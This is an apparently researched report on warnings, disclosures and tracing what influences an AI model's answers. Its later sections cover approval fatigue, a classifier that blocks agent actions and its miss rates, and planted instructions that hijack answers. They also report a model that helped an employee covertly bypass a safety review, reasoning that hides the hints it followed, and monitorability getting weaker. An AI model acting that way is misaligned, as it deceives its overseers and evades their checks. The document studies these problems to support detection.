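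The padlock, the personal picture and the company name all appear when nothing is wrong. Someone in danger has to notice that they are missing, which is much harder than noticing something that has appeared. People have to remember that the symbol belongs there, check for it on every visit, usually while they are trying to pay a bill, and know that its absence is a bad sign. The customers who lost their picture saw a maintenance notice that offered an explanation.

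This fits a wider pattern that psychologists call the feature-positive effect, in which people and animals learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence. In slides about their study, Thompson and colleagues compared the two kinds of sign to a "check engine" light and an "engine OK" light on a dashboard. A driver could easily go for weeks without noticing that the "engine OK" light had gone out.

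von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, measured both reactions in one survey. They showed 1,880 people an unfamiliar web shop and asked them to imagine wondering whether it was safe to order plants there. Some saw a padlock, some saw a neutral icon and some saw no icon at all. The last row of this table follows from the others.

| | Padlock | No icon |
|---|---|---|
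| Mentioned the padlock or its absence | 44% | 26% |
| Would order, among those who mentioned it | 89% | 17% |
| Would order, among the rest | 69% | 61% |
| Would order, overall | 78% | 50% |

People were more likely to mention a padlock that was present than one that was missing, even though the question had prompted them to think about safety. But those who noticed it was missing took its absence very seriously, and overall the padlock had a large effect on whether people would order. Nobody reacted in the bank experiment, probably because the bank's customers were trying to look something up, whereas the survey asked people to look for reasons to trust the shop.

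People also click on the icon far more often when asked about security than when browsing on their own. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, half clicked on the padlock. In the field, people opened the panel behind it on a fraction of a percent of page loads. Testing a disclosure by asking people to find it will therefore overstate how often they would open it unprompted.

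### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

People who notice the padlock often misread it. Only 11% of people in the survey gave it just the meaning browser makers intended. 59% gave that meaning but added others, such as that it was safe to enter data or that the site respected their privacy, and 30% had other ideas altogether. The padlock means neither of those things, and criminals benefit from the confusion. In an experiment by Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, HTTPS raised clicks on phishing links from 60% to 72%.

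In May 2023, Google announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral "tune" icon. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives two main reasons: HTTPS had become so common that security should be the default state, and the new icon would make a site's settings easier to find. In a passage quoted by Chrome Unboxed, the post says that Internet Explorer once popped up an alert to tell people their connection was secure, which Google compared to the "Everything's Okay" alarm in *The Simpsons*. The change was due in Chrome 117 in September 2023, according to Winaero's *Google Chrome replaces the “Lock” icon in the address bar* (2023).

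Chrome kept its warnings for insecure connections (TechSpot, 2023). Google had in effect replaced an indicator that a connection was secure with a warning when it was not. It could do so because browsers can reliably tell whether a connection is encrypted, and because unencrypted connections had become unusual enough to be worth pointing out.

An assistant's operator should probably follow the same rule and mark influenced answers instead of putting a reassuring badge on the others. But users may then assume an unmarked answer is free of influence, even when planted text that the operator missed has shaped it.

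### Warnings on emails and lessons about them

Passive signs have worked better in email. Lain and colleagues (2022) sent simulated phishing emails to about 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months. Warnings on the suspicious messages helped people avoid them. Employees who were instead given a lesson after clicking on a phishing link did worse on later emails than those given none.

The second result surprised many people because companies spend a lot on this kind of training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues examined it again in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw training material whenever they clicked the link. The material was either a page to read or an interactive exercise,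 and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for. A control group saw only an error page.

Training reduced the share of people who clicked by a statistically significant average of 1.7 percentage points, but the content of the email mattered far more. An email about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better, since people who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year.

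One reason is that people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of sessions. They completed their first session no more often than later ones, so fatigue doesn't seem to be the cause. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail afterwards than those who left it unfinished, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

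These results should lower expectations for warnings that include training. In the 2019 experiment that added training to Chrome's phishing warning, people were still better at spotting fake pages after the warnings had gone. But Ho and colleagues point out that volunteers in laboratory studies often spend several minutes on training material, whereas employees with work to do close it at once. An assistant's users are more like those employees than like the laboratory volunteers.

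A warning on a suspicious email requires much less of people than a lesson about phishing does. Someone who had the lesson in March has to remember it in June, suspect an email that looks like a routine message from the personnel department, and work out which advice applies. With a warning, software has already flagged the email as suspicious, and the warning appears when the person is deciding what to do. It also reaches everyone who opens the email. In the hospital trial, only people who clicked received a lesson, typically about a tenth of the staff in any month, although many of the others would click on a later email.

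A warning like this is only as reliable as the filter that triggers it. If the filter misses a phishing email, the recipient gets no warning and has only the half-remembered lesson. If the filter flags a legitimate email, the recipient may ignore something important. Counting clicks on simulated phishing emails can't measure how often that happens.

Most assistants currently rely on something closer to the lesson. They show a permanent line under the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes. That is true of every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which one to check. The equivalent of an email warning would be a note on a particular answer, such as "a sponsor's payment moved this hotel up the list".

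### Labels on advertisements

Labels on search ads are also attached to a particular item, and their wording affects how often people click. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) changed the labels on search engines' ads for a random group of users. Those who saw "Paid Advertisements" clicked on 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored links", and on 27% fewer than those who saw "Ads". The effect was strongest among people with little education or little experience online.

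The two ordinary labels therefore performed about equally, which suggests that OpenAI's change from "Sponsored" to "Ad" made less difference than adding the word "paid" might have. Fewer clicks don't always mean better decisions, because someone searching for a plumber may be well served by a plumber's ad.

People find it much harder to recognise an ad that looks like its surroundings. Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news page with an article that a company had paid for, and fewer than one in ten realised it was advertising. People recognised it more often when the label was in the middle or at the bottom of the page rather than at the top, and when the label included the word "advertising" or "sponsored". The researchers then tracked the eye movements of a second group and found that position mattered because it affected whether people looked at the label. Readers probably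 start at the headline and skip whatever is above it.

A meta-analysis of experiments on labelling sponsored content by Eisend and colleagues (2020) found that labels help people recognise advertising. They also make people think less of the brand and find the message less credible. That could be healthy scepticism or a general distrust that makes people reject good advice too, and measures of attitude can't distinguish between the two.

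A sponsored recommendation inside an assistant's answer resembles the paid article more than the search ad, because it has the same typeface and voice as the text around it and no box to set it apart. A notice at the top of the conversation would be in the position that worked worst in Wojdynski and Evans's study, and it would have scrolled off the screen by the tenth question. Users would be more likely to notice a label containing the word "paid" beside the recommended product.

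## Why do people stop paying attention to warnings?

People may stop paying attention to a warning because they have seen it too often, or because it has usually not been useful. Although these causes tend to occur together, since a warning that appears constantly is rarely right every time, they need different remedies. Redesigning a warning may counteract the effect of repetition, but it won't help if the warning is wrong nine times out of ten.

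### Habituation and recovery

Habituation means responding less to a stimulus as it repeats. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017), Vance, Kirwan and colleagues call it the most basic form of learning and note that biologists have found it in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones. It is useful because an animal that kept reacting to every harmless sound would have less energy to react to dangerous ones.

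According to the theory these researchers use, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first appears and compares later stimuli with that model. If they match, the brain automatically responds less. After a rest, the memory has faded and the match is poorer, so the response can return, which is called recovery. A stimulus that looks different also matches poorly, so changing a warning's appearance should keep people's attention for longer.

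Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains and found that activity in the visual areas fell sharply the second time a warning appeared (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the full results of a later, longer version of the experiment, run by much the same team. Fifteen people spent half an hour in a brain scanner at the same time on five consecutive weekdays, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings were. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day in the same form. Another 20 appeared four times a day with a different alteration each time: a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software, and some of these were new each day so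 that the researchers could tell habituation from tiredness.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell each time a warning was repeated, and the number of points people's eyes rested on in each warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and by the last day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. The warnings that changed their appearance lost less attention, both within each day and over the week.

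Participants saw 160 security warnings a day while lying in a scanner, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly people habituate in ordinary life. Paying less attention also doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, because someone may barely glance at a familiar warning and still know what to do.

### Three weeks of app permissions

To measure decisions, Vance and colleagues built an app store and told students that it had nothing to do with the research team. Every weekday for three weeks, the students used their own Android phones to install and rank three of ten little-known apps. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

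Most of the permissions were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper, but four would let an app charge purchases to the user's credit card, delete photos, record audio at any time or sell browsing data. The researchers told the students not to install any app that asked for one of these four, and the students had to pass a quiz on the list before they started. They therefore knew which apps to refuse, and the experiment tested whether they would keep reading the warnings closely enough to do so.

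The warning always had the same design for 55 of the students and changed each time for the other 47, with 16 versions in all, half of them animated. The 102 students saw 7,248 warnings, or just under five each per weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a dangerous permission. Adherence here is the share of those dangerous apps that students refused.

| Warning | Adherence at the start | Adherence after three weeks |
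|---|---|---|
| Fixed appearance | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the students' decisions. For the fixed warning, its main terms give this curve:

adherence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2.082 − 0.027n)))

Here n is the number of warnings a student has already seen, whether dangerous or harmless. With no earlier warnings, the formula gives 89% adherence. Each further warning lowers the odds of refusing a dangerous app by less than 3%, so adherence falls to 82% after 20 warnings, 73% after 40 and 54% after 71, which is about how many the average student saw. With the changing warning, the decline per warning was less than half as steep (0.012 instead of 0.027), so adherence starting at 89% would fall to 77% after 71 warnings.

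The curve leaves out recovery after a break. In the full model, a break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds that a student would refuse the next dangerous app, which would raise adherence after 71 warnings from 54% to 72%. That estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could be close to zero or much larger. The curve also leaves out the considerable differences between students. The number of warnings and the other measured factors explained about 10% of the variation in decisions, and adding differences between students raised this to 35%.

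The curve can only illustrate what might happen with a chatbot. If an assistant put a notice on every answer, someone who asked 20 questions a day would see 71 notices within four days. If it put a notice on one answer in 50, seeing that many would take about six months. The real rate of decline would surely differ, partly because the students had to respond to each warning, whereas people can scroll past a notice in a chat. Still, it's reasonable to expect that a notice on every answer would lose its effect much sooner than an occasional one. Chrome's redesigned SSL warning, which people rarely saw, kept its effect for months.

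Repetition may not explain the whole decline in the field study. None of the apps did any harm, so the students may have learned that the dangerous permissions had no consequences. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were just as harmless for the students who saw changing warnings, and their adherence fell much less. That is a good reason to think repetition caused much of the difference between the groups, but it doesn't explain why adherence to the changing warnings still fell by 11 points.

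The researchers also analysed only the dangerous permissions, so the changing warnings may have improved the students' judgment or only made them more cautious. Warnings that keep jiggling and turning red might make people nervous about every app, including the harmless ones.

### Making people handle the text

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to design warnings that people would still notice after very heavy repetition. They paid 872 online workers to spend five minutes dismissing the same pop-up window as many times as they could by clicking "Yes". At first, a line of text in the window counted their dismissals, which was of no use to them, and the "No" button did not work. After about two and a half minutes, the button started working and the text changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

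Only 14% of people who saw a plain window pressed "No" the first time they could, although doing so would have saved them time without reducing their pay. Printing the line in yellow on black made almost no difference (15%). Designs that blocked the "Yes" button until people had waited or done something worked much better, with between 44% and 74% pressing "No". The rate was 58% when people had to drag the mouse across the text, and highest when they had to retype it.

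Everyone in that experiment had seen the window many times, so it could not measure how much repetition had reduced their attention. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), varied the amount of repetition. With the plain window, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third under heavy repetition. The share did not fall with the two designs that forced people to interact with the text itself.

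Making people drag the mouse across a line of text slows them down. They needed a median of 37 seconds the first time. With practice this fell below five seconds, but the design still added three or four seconds to each window. Few people would accept that delay on every chatbot answer, though it might be acceptable before they apply for a payday loan that a sponsor has paid the assistant to promote.

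Forcing people to stop can also discourage them from going ahead when it is safe. In another experiment in the 2013 paper, an online game appeared to ask for access to the player's computer. Some people saw a harmless request to store a cookie, and others a request for access to every file. The last column is the difference between the other two and measures how well people distinguished the two requests.

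| Design of the request | Allowed the harmless request | Allowed the dangerous request | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57% | 51% | 7 points |
| Animated highlight, 5-second delay | 36% | 27% | 9 points |
| Animated highlight, 10-second delay | 24% | 19% | 5 points |
| Retype the text | 23% | 7% | 16 points |

Most of these groups had fewer than 40 people. Only retyping significantly improved on the plain request, and only when the researchers counted just the people who could not later say what they had allowed. The ten-second delay cut the share of people who allowed the dangerous request by more than half, but it cut the share who allowed the harmless one by about as much. Retyping seems to have made people more discerning, but it also deterred many of them from a harmless game.

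### Ordinary notifications wear out warnings too

People can tire of a warning they have never seen before if it resembles something they see all the time. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a notification showed the person's score, and they had to click "Continue". Some people saw a browser security warning right after the first picture, before any notifications, while others saw one after 14 notifications.

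One warning, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score notification. The researchers estimated from a fitted model that about 25% of people allowed the request if it came first and 46% if it came after the notifications. A request to install a browser extension also looked similar, and the share of people who allowed it rose from 25% to 39%, though the evidence for that increase is weaker. Responses to two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and one about opening a spreadsheet that could run code, did not change significantly.

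Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it no faster after 14 notifications than at the start. The role of appearance is less certain, because the warnings also differed in content. People may be more wary of an unexpected program than of a request for their location.

People get a lot of practice dismissing browser prompts. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021), in *"Shhh...be Quiet!"*, report that 74% of Chrome's permission prompts ask whether a website may send notifications, and that desktop users agree to only 10% of those. An assistant's disclosure that looked like one of these prompts, or like a cookie banner, might be easy to ignore from the first day.

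### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents now produce many prompts of their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests and called the problem "approval fatigue". By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

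Most of the commands are safe to approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous approval requests by having an outside firm pay 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

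That decline looks like habituation, though testers who reached 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the requests with software, so it had an interest in human approval looking bad. The early figure is perhaps more worrying than the decline, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few requests in that session. They may already have been used to such requests before the study, or not have understood the command.

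Anthropic addressed this by asking people less often. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, now checks Claude's actions instead. In the same study, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Since August it has been the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The old approval requests return only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

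An assistant could handle disclosure similarly, with software that checks every answer and flags the few that look distorted. Users would see far fewer notices, which should slow habituation. But the flags would deserve attention only if enough of them were right.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose that a hidden influence has distorted 1% of an assistant's answers. A detector flags 90% of the distorted answers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That sounds like a fairly good detector. Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how reliable the evidence for it is, gives the chance that a flagged answer really is distorted:

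chance that a flag is right = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

If 100 of 10,000 answers are distorted, the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound answers. That makes 585 flags, 90 of them correct, so a user who checked every flagged answer would find nothing wrong about 85% of the time.

The flag is still informative, because the chance of distortion rises from 1% to 15% when an answer is flagged. But users would have trouble noticing this from experience, because they would mostly remember checking answers that turned out to be fine.

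Catching more of the distorted answers would barely help. Even if the detector caught all of them, only 17% of its flags would be right. Reducing wrong flags from 5% of sound answers to 0.5% would help more, raising the figure to 65%. Accuracy also depends on how common distorted answers are. On a site where 20% of answers were distorted, the original detector's flags would be right about 82% of the time. The same detector could therefore be useful on a travel site with many sponsored flights but a nuisance in an assistant that rarely carries sponsorship.

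Reducing false alarms usually means missing more of the real cases. Anthropic's classifier has a quick first stage that, on its own, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reviews whatever the first one blocks. With both stages, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones, in a sample of only 52 real cases. If 1% of actions were dangerous, the second stage would raise the share of correct blocks from about 10% to 68%. These figures don't show how accurately software can detect a distorted answer.

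### Can it be rational to ignore a warning?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. The advice protects them from some attacks, but the effort of following it can outweigh the harm those attacks would do. He estimated that if people spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth roughly a hundred times all the money lost to phishing. He also argued that practically every certificate warning people saw was a false alarm. On this view, people who click through these warnings have correctly learned that they are seldom worth reading.

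His argument can be applied to the detector above. Assume that checking a flagged answer always reveals whether it is distorted. Checking is then worthwhile if

chance that the flag is right × loss from a distorted answer > cost of checking

If an answer has a 15% chance of being distorted, checking it is worthwhile only when the user's potential loss is at least 6.5 times the effort of checking. A two-minute check is worthwhile if a distorted answer would lose the user more than 13 minutes, or the equivalent in money. Paying twice as much for a flight is easily a large enough loss, but getting a mediocre recipe isn't.

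One reply to Herley is that averages hide the people with the most to lose, such as the Syrians whose Facebook traffic was allegedly under attack. A person's calculation also leaves out harm to others, for example when an attacker takes over their email account and uses it to deceive their friends.

It's also doubtful that people who ignore a warning have considered it at all. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, observe that people may always choose whatever lets them carry on working, especially if they don't understand the risk. Experts, they note, dismiss some warnings that they understand but consider unimportant. Herley's account fits the experts well, but the others dismiss warnings without knowing whether they were worth their time.

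The pop-up experiment is harder to classify. People who missed the instruction to press "No" lost time, so ignoring the text was a mistake on that occasion. But the text had been useless every time before, so it was reasonable to stop reading it, even though that habit can fail when a warning matters.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, tested whether people pay more attention to warnings when ignoring them costs money. They adapted the pop-up experiment and ran it online with 1,236 people. Participants earned a small bonus for clicking through a harmless warning but lost everything they had earned so far if they clicked through a real one. People with money at stake ignored the real warnings less often, and larger bonuses had a stronger effect. Losing the money once also made people more careful, at least for a short time.

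This supports Herley's view that attention depends on what people stand to lose. But repetition still made people less likely to respond to the real warnings, even with money at stake, so his view can't be the whole explanation. Dealing with the warnings was also the participants' main task, as in the original experiment. In ordinary life, a warning interrupts something else, and any loss may not appear until weeks later. A traveller who overpays for a sponsored flight may never find out, and so would never get the reminder that made participants more careful.

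### What people infer when there is no flag

Labelling some items can change how people see the rest. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. They showed people true and false news headlines and attached warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings made people less likely to believe the labelled headlines but slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without a warning, presumably because they assumed someone had checked those.

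Their second experiment, with 1,568 people, measured which headlines people would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing about 30% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines were labelled "false", people would consider sharing 16% of those and 36% of the unlabelled ones. By these figures, labelling reduces the overall sharing of false headlines only if at least about a third of them are labelled. This assumes that the effect on unlabelled headlines stays the same however many others are labelled, which may not be true.

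The effect doesn't always appear. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020) found that labels such as "Rated false" reduced belief in the headlines that carried them without changing belief in unlabeled headlines. In the same study, a general warning about misleading articles made people believe true headlines less. The "can make mistakes" line under many chat boxes could likewise lower trust in good answers.

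It can be reasonable to trust an answer more when it isn't flagged. In the earlier example, the detector leaves 9,415 answers unflagged and only ten of them are distorted, so an unflagged answer has about a 0.1% chance of being distorted, compared with 1% for answers in general. But if the detector caught only 10% of the distorted answers, the chance would be 0.95%, barely below the 1% for answers in general. Users couldn't tell the two cases apart by looking at an unflagged answer.

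Users who see reliable notices about sponsors could easily conclude that the assistant is equally open about everything else. This is a particular danger with planted text, which an operator may well miss.

Pennycook and colleagues found that the implied truth effect disappeared when they also labelled some of the true headlines as true, because people could then tell an unchecked headline from a verified one. An assistant could similarly mark the answers it had checked and say what it had checked them for. But if most answers passed, nearly all of them would carry the mark, and people would soon stop looking at it. Those who still looked might take it as a promise that the answer was right, much as many people take the browser padlock to mean that a website is trustworthy.

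## Can a system tell what influenced its own answer?

The detector in the last example and its error rates were hypothetical. A real detector would need a way to find out whether a sponsor's payment or a planted memory had changed a particular answer, and a disclosure can't be more accurate than the information behind it. An assistant's software can keep good records of what went into the model, but it is much harder to find out how each item affected the answer, and asking the model is not a reliable way to do so.

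### What was present and what made a difference

An operator's logs can show that an advertiser bought a placement, that the software loaded a memory, or that a search returned a certain page. Such facts are easy to report and rarely wrong, but they reveal little about how the input affected the answer. In the flight experiments, for instance, Claude 4.5 Opus usually recommended the cheap flight even though its system prompt included the sponsors' names.

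To know whether a source made a difference, the operator needs a counterfactual, meaning the answer the model would have given without it. The usual measure compares the probability of the same answer in the two cases:

influence of a source = log p(answer with the source) − log p(answer without it)

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the term leave-one-out attribution for measuring how much the log probability of an answer falls when one source is removed and everything else is kept. Suppose a travel assistant recommends the Harbour Hotel with probability 0.60 when its system prompt contains a sponsor's line, and 0.20 when the operator deletes the line. The line's influence is ln 0.60 − ln 0.20 = ln 3, or about 1.1. Zero would mean the line made no difference, and a negative number would mean it made the recommendation less likely.

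This number is a ratio, so a line that raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.003 would have the same influence, although it would change only two answers in a thousand. The number also describes a tendency across many replies, not the cause of any single one. Out of every 60 travellers who get the recommendation, about 20 would have got it anyway, assuming the line never stops the model from recommending the hotel. If the operator told each traveller that the payment changed their recommendation, that would be true for two in three, and the operator couldn't tell which ones. The operator could accurately tell all of them that the payment made the recommendation three times as likely.

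The operator also has to decide what counts as the answer. A sponsor's line might change the wording of a reply but not which hotel it recommends, so the probability of recommending the hotel is more useful than the probability of the exact text. Deleting the line is different from replacing it with an order to serve only the customer, and such an order made GPT-5.1 favour the sponsors more.

### Running the model again

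The simplest way to estimate these probabilities is to run the model many times with the source and many times without it. One run of each is not enough, because models choose their words partly at random. If the assistant recommended the hotel 60% of the time with or without the sponsor's line, two runs would still disagree 48% of the time. *ConMem* (2026) compares answers with and without a stored memory. It separates the quality of the answers from whether the memory changed them, so that chance variation doesn't count against the memory.

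Thirty runs of each kind would very likely reveal a difference between 0.60 and 0.20, but reliably detecting a difference between 0.60 and 0.55 would take about 1,500 runs of each.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. Their program, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

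Another investigation examined why a model had helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review. It traced the behaviour to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". An operator who had written that instruction would be unlikely to think of disclosing it.

Each investigation cost $1 to $2 when Claude Opus ran it, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. That is very little to pay to audit a system prompt that a million customers will encounter, but too much to pay for every answer.

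### How ContextCite works

An assistant's input can contain hundreds of sentences, and testing them one at a time is slow. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the influence of all of them together:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and keep the answer that the model has already given.
2. Delete a random selection of the sources, each with a one-in-two chance, and compute how probable the original answer is given the rest. The model doesn't write a new answer. It processes the old one once, in what engineers call a forward pass, and the software reads off the probabilities. Repeat this with other random selections, 32 times or more.
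3. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, whereas log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear formula better.
4. Fit a formula in which each source adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whenever it is present. These amounts are the attribution scores.

The fitted formula is

log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

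Here v₁ is 1 if the first source was kept and 0 if it was deleted, w₁ is that source's score, d is the number of sources and b is a baseline. In the hotel example, deleting the sponsor's line cuts the odds from 1.5 to 0.25, so the line's score would be about ln 6, or 1.8. This score is on a different scale from the 1.1 above, but a source whose removal lowers the probability more still scores higher.

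One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences and uses only 32 deletions, and ordinary regression can't determine 98 unknown scores from 32 measurements. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which penalises the total size of the scores and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. This works because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences, and in the example only two mattered.

Random deletion also detects the influence of duplicated text, which leave-one-out misses. Suppose the sponsor's line is in both the system prompt and a retrieved page, and either copy is enough to raise the hotel's probability to 0.60. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each copy an influence of zero. ContextCite deletes both copies about a quarter of the time, and its formula would give each a score of roughly 0.9. The formula still can't represent the fact that either copy would have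 been enough on its own.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and with 32 deletions it matched or beat the alternatives. When they planted instructions in the context to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but every answer has a most influential source, usually a harmless one, so a person or another program still has to recognise the text as an attack.

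ContextCite finds the sources that caused a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a fact wrong, no source supports the error, but ContextCite should identify the misread sentence. Conversely, a page that a model cites may support an answer it would have given without that page.

### Making attribution cheaper

ContextCite takes at least 32 forward passes per answer, and leave-one-out takes one for each source plus one more. Liu and colleagues sped up leave-one-out by reusing computations for the text before each deletion, testing whole paragraphs before individual sentences, and using a small model from the same family in place of the large one. Together, these changes made it more than 300 times faster in some cases, and attributing an answer then took a thirtieth of the time needed to write it.

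*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) goes further by using numbers that the model already computes. These numbers come from the model's many attention heads, components that set how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Averaging over all the heads is unreliable because many of them attend to irrelevant words. The paper's method, AT2, uses random deletions to learn how much weight to give each head. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, after which each attribution takes less compute than half a pass. Spread over a million answers, the training would add about 0.06 of a pass to each.

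Neither shortcut guarantees accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does. The number of model evaluations it needs depends on how much error the user will tolerate, not on the length of the prompt, and halving the error slightly more than doubles that number. The guarantee assumes that the model responds to partial deletions in a mathematically well-behaved way, and the experiments used a model with only a billion parameters.

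Influence is harder to trace in agents because it can pass through several steps. A stored memory might change what an agent searches for, and the search might then change what it recommends. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through these multi-step conversations using either ContextCite, which takes 64 passes per call, or attention, which takes one. Which method was more accurate depended on the model.

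Access to the model may matter more than the amount of computation. ContextCite needs the model's output probabilities. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), which proposes an alternative, points out that the leading commercial models typically don't expose them. AT2 needs data from deeper inside the model. A developer such as OpenAI could therefore attribute answers with very little computation, but a travel site that rents its model may have to run it repeatedly. Most of these tests used documents such as news articles, so it's unclear how well the methods would work on a sponsor's line in a system prompt.

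### Tracing an answer to its training data

An operator can't remove a habit learned in training by deleting a line. Measuring exactly how a training document affected an answer would require retraining the model without that document, which is not feasible for a large model. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, avoid retraining by using calculus to estimate how an answer would change if one training document counted for slightly less. Grosse and colleagues applied them to large language models in 2023. The estimates are approximate, and the accuracy guarantees that Liaw and colleagues mention are for convex learning problems, which are much simpler than training a language model.

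OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has the easier task of searching the public training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. A match proves that the words were in the training data, just as a log of retrieved pages proves that the pages were retrieved. In either case, the model might have given the same answer without that text.

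Investigators can often identify a model's habit without knowing where it came from. One CHIVE investigation examined a model that had replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. The model did the same with other MATLAB requests but never with R or JavaScript. An operator could test for brand preferences similarly, by swapping the names of two hotels while keeping their descriptions the same. If the recommendation follows the name, the model has a preference that users might want to know about, whichever documents caused it.

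### The model's own account

When models explain their answers, they often leave out something that influenced them. Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding cues to questions, such as a suggested answer. The models often followed the cue and then justified the answer without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The rate at which these models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises this result and later work. Reasoning models report what influenced them more faithfully than other models do, but they still leave out a lot.

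*CRoS* (2026) describes how a current version of the test works. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and count the cases in which the model switches to it. Another model then checks whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

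This score ignores hints that made no difference, so a model that listed every hint as an influence would score 100%. Its disclosures would be no more useful than a permanent notice about sponsors. A useful test also has to include harmless hints, as one of the tests by Karvonen and colleagues does.

Written reasoning can mislead in other ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies cases where models should have stuck to a source text but departed from it because of habits from safety training. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning on one set of sources, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer, so a reader could at least see that it had disputed the source. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that its answer departed from the document.

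The newest evidence suggests that this problem will get worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

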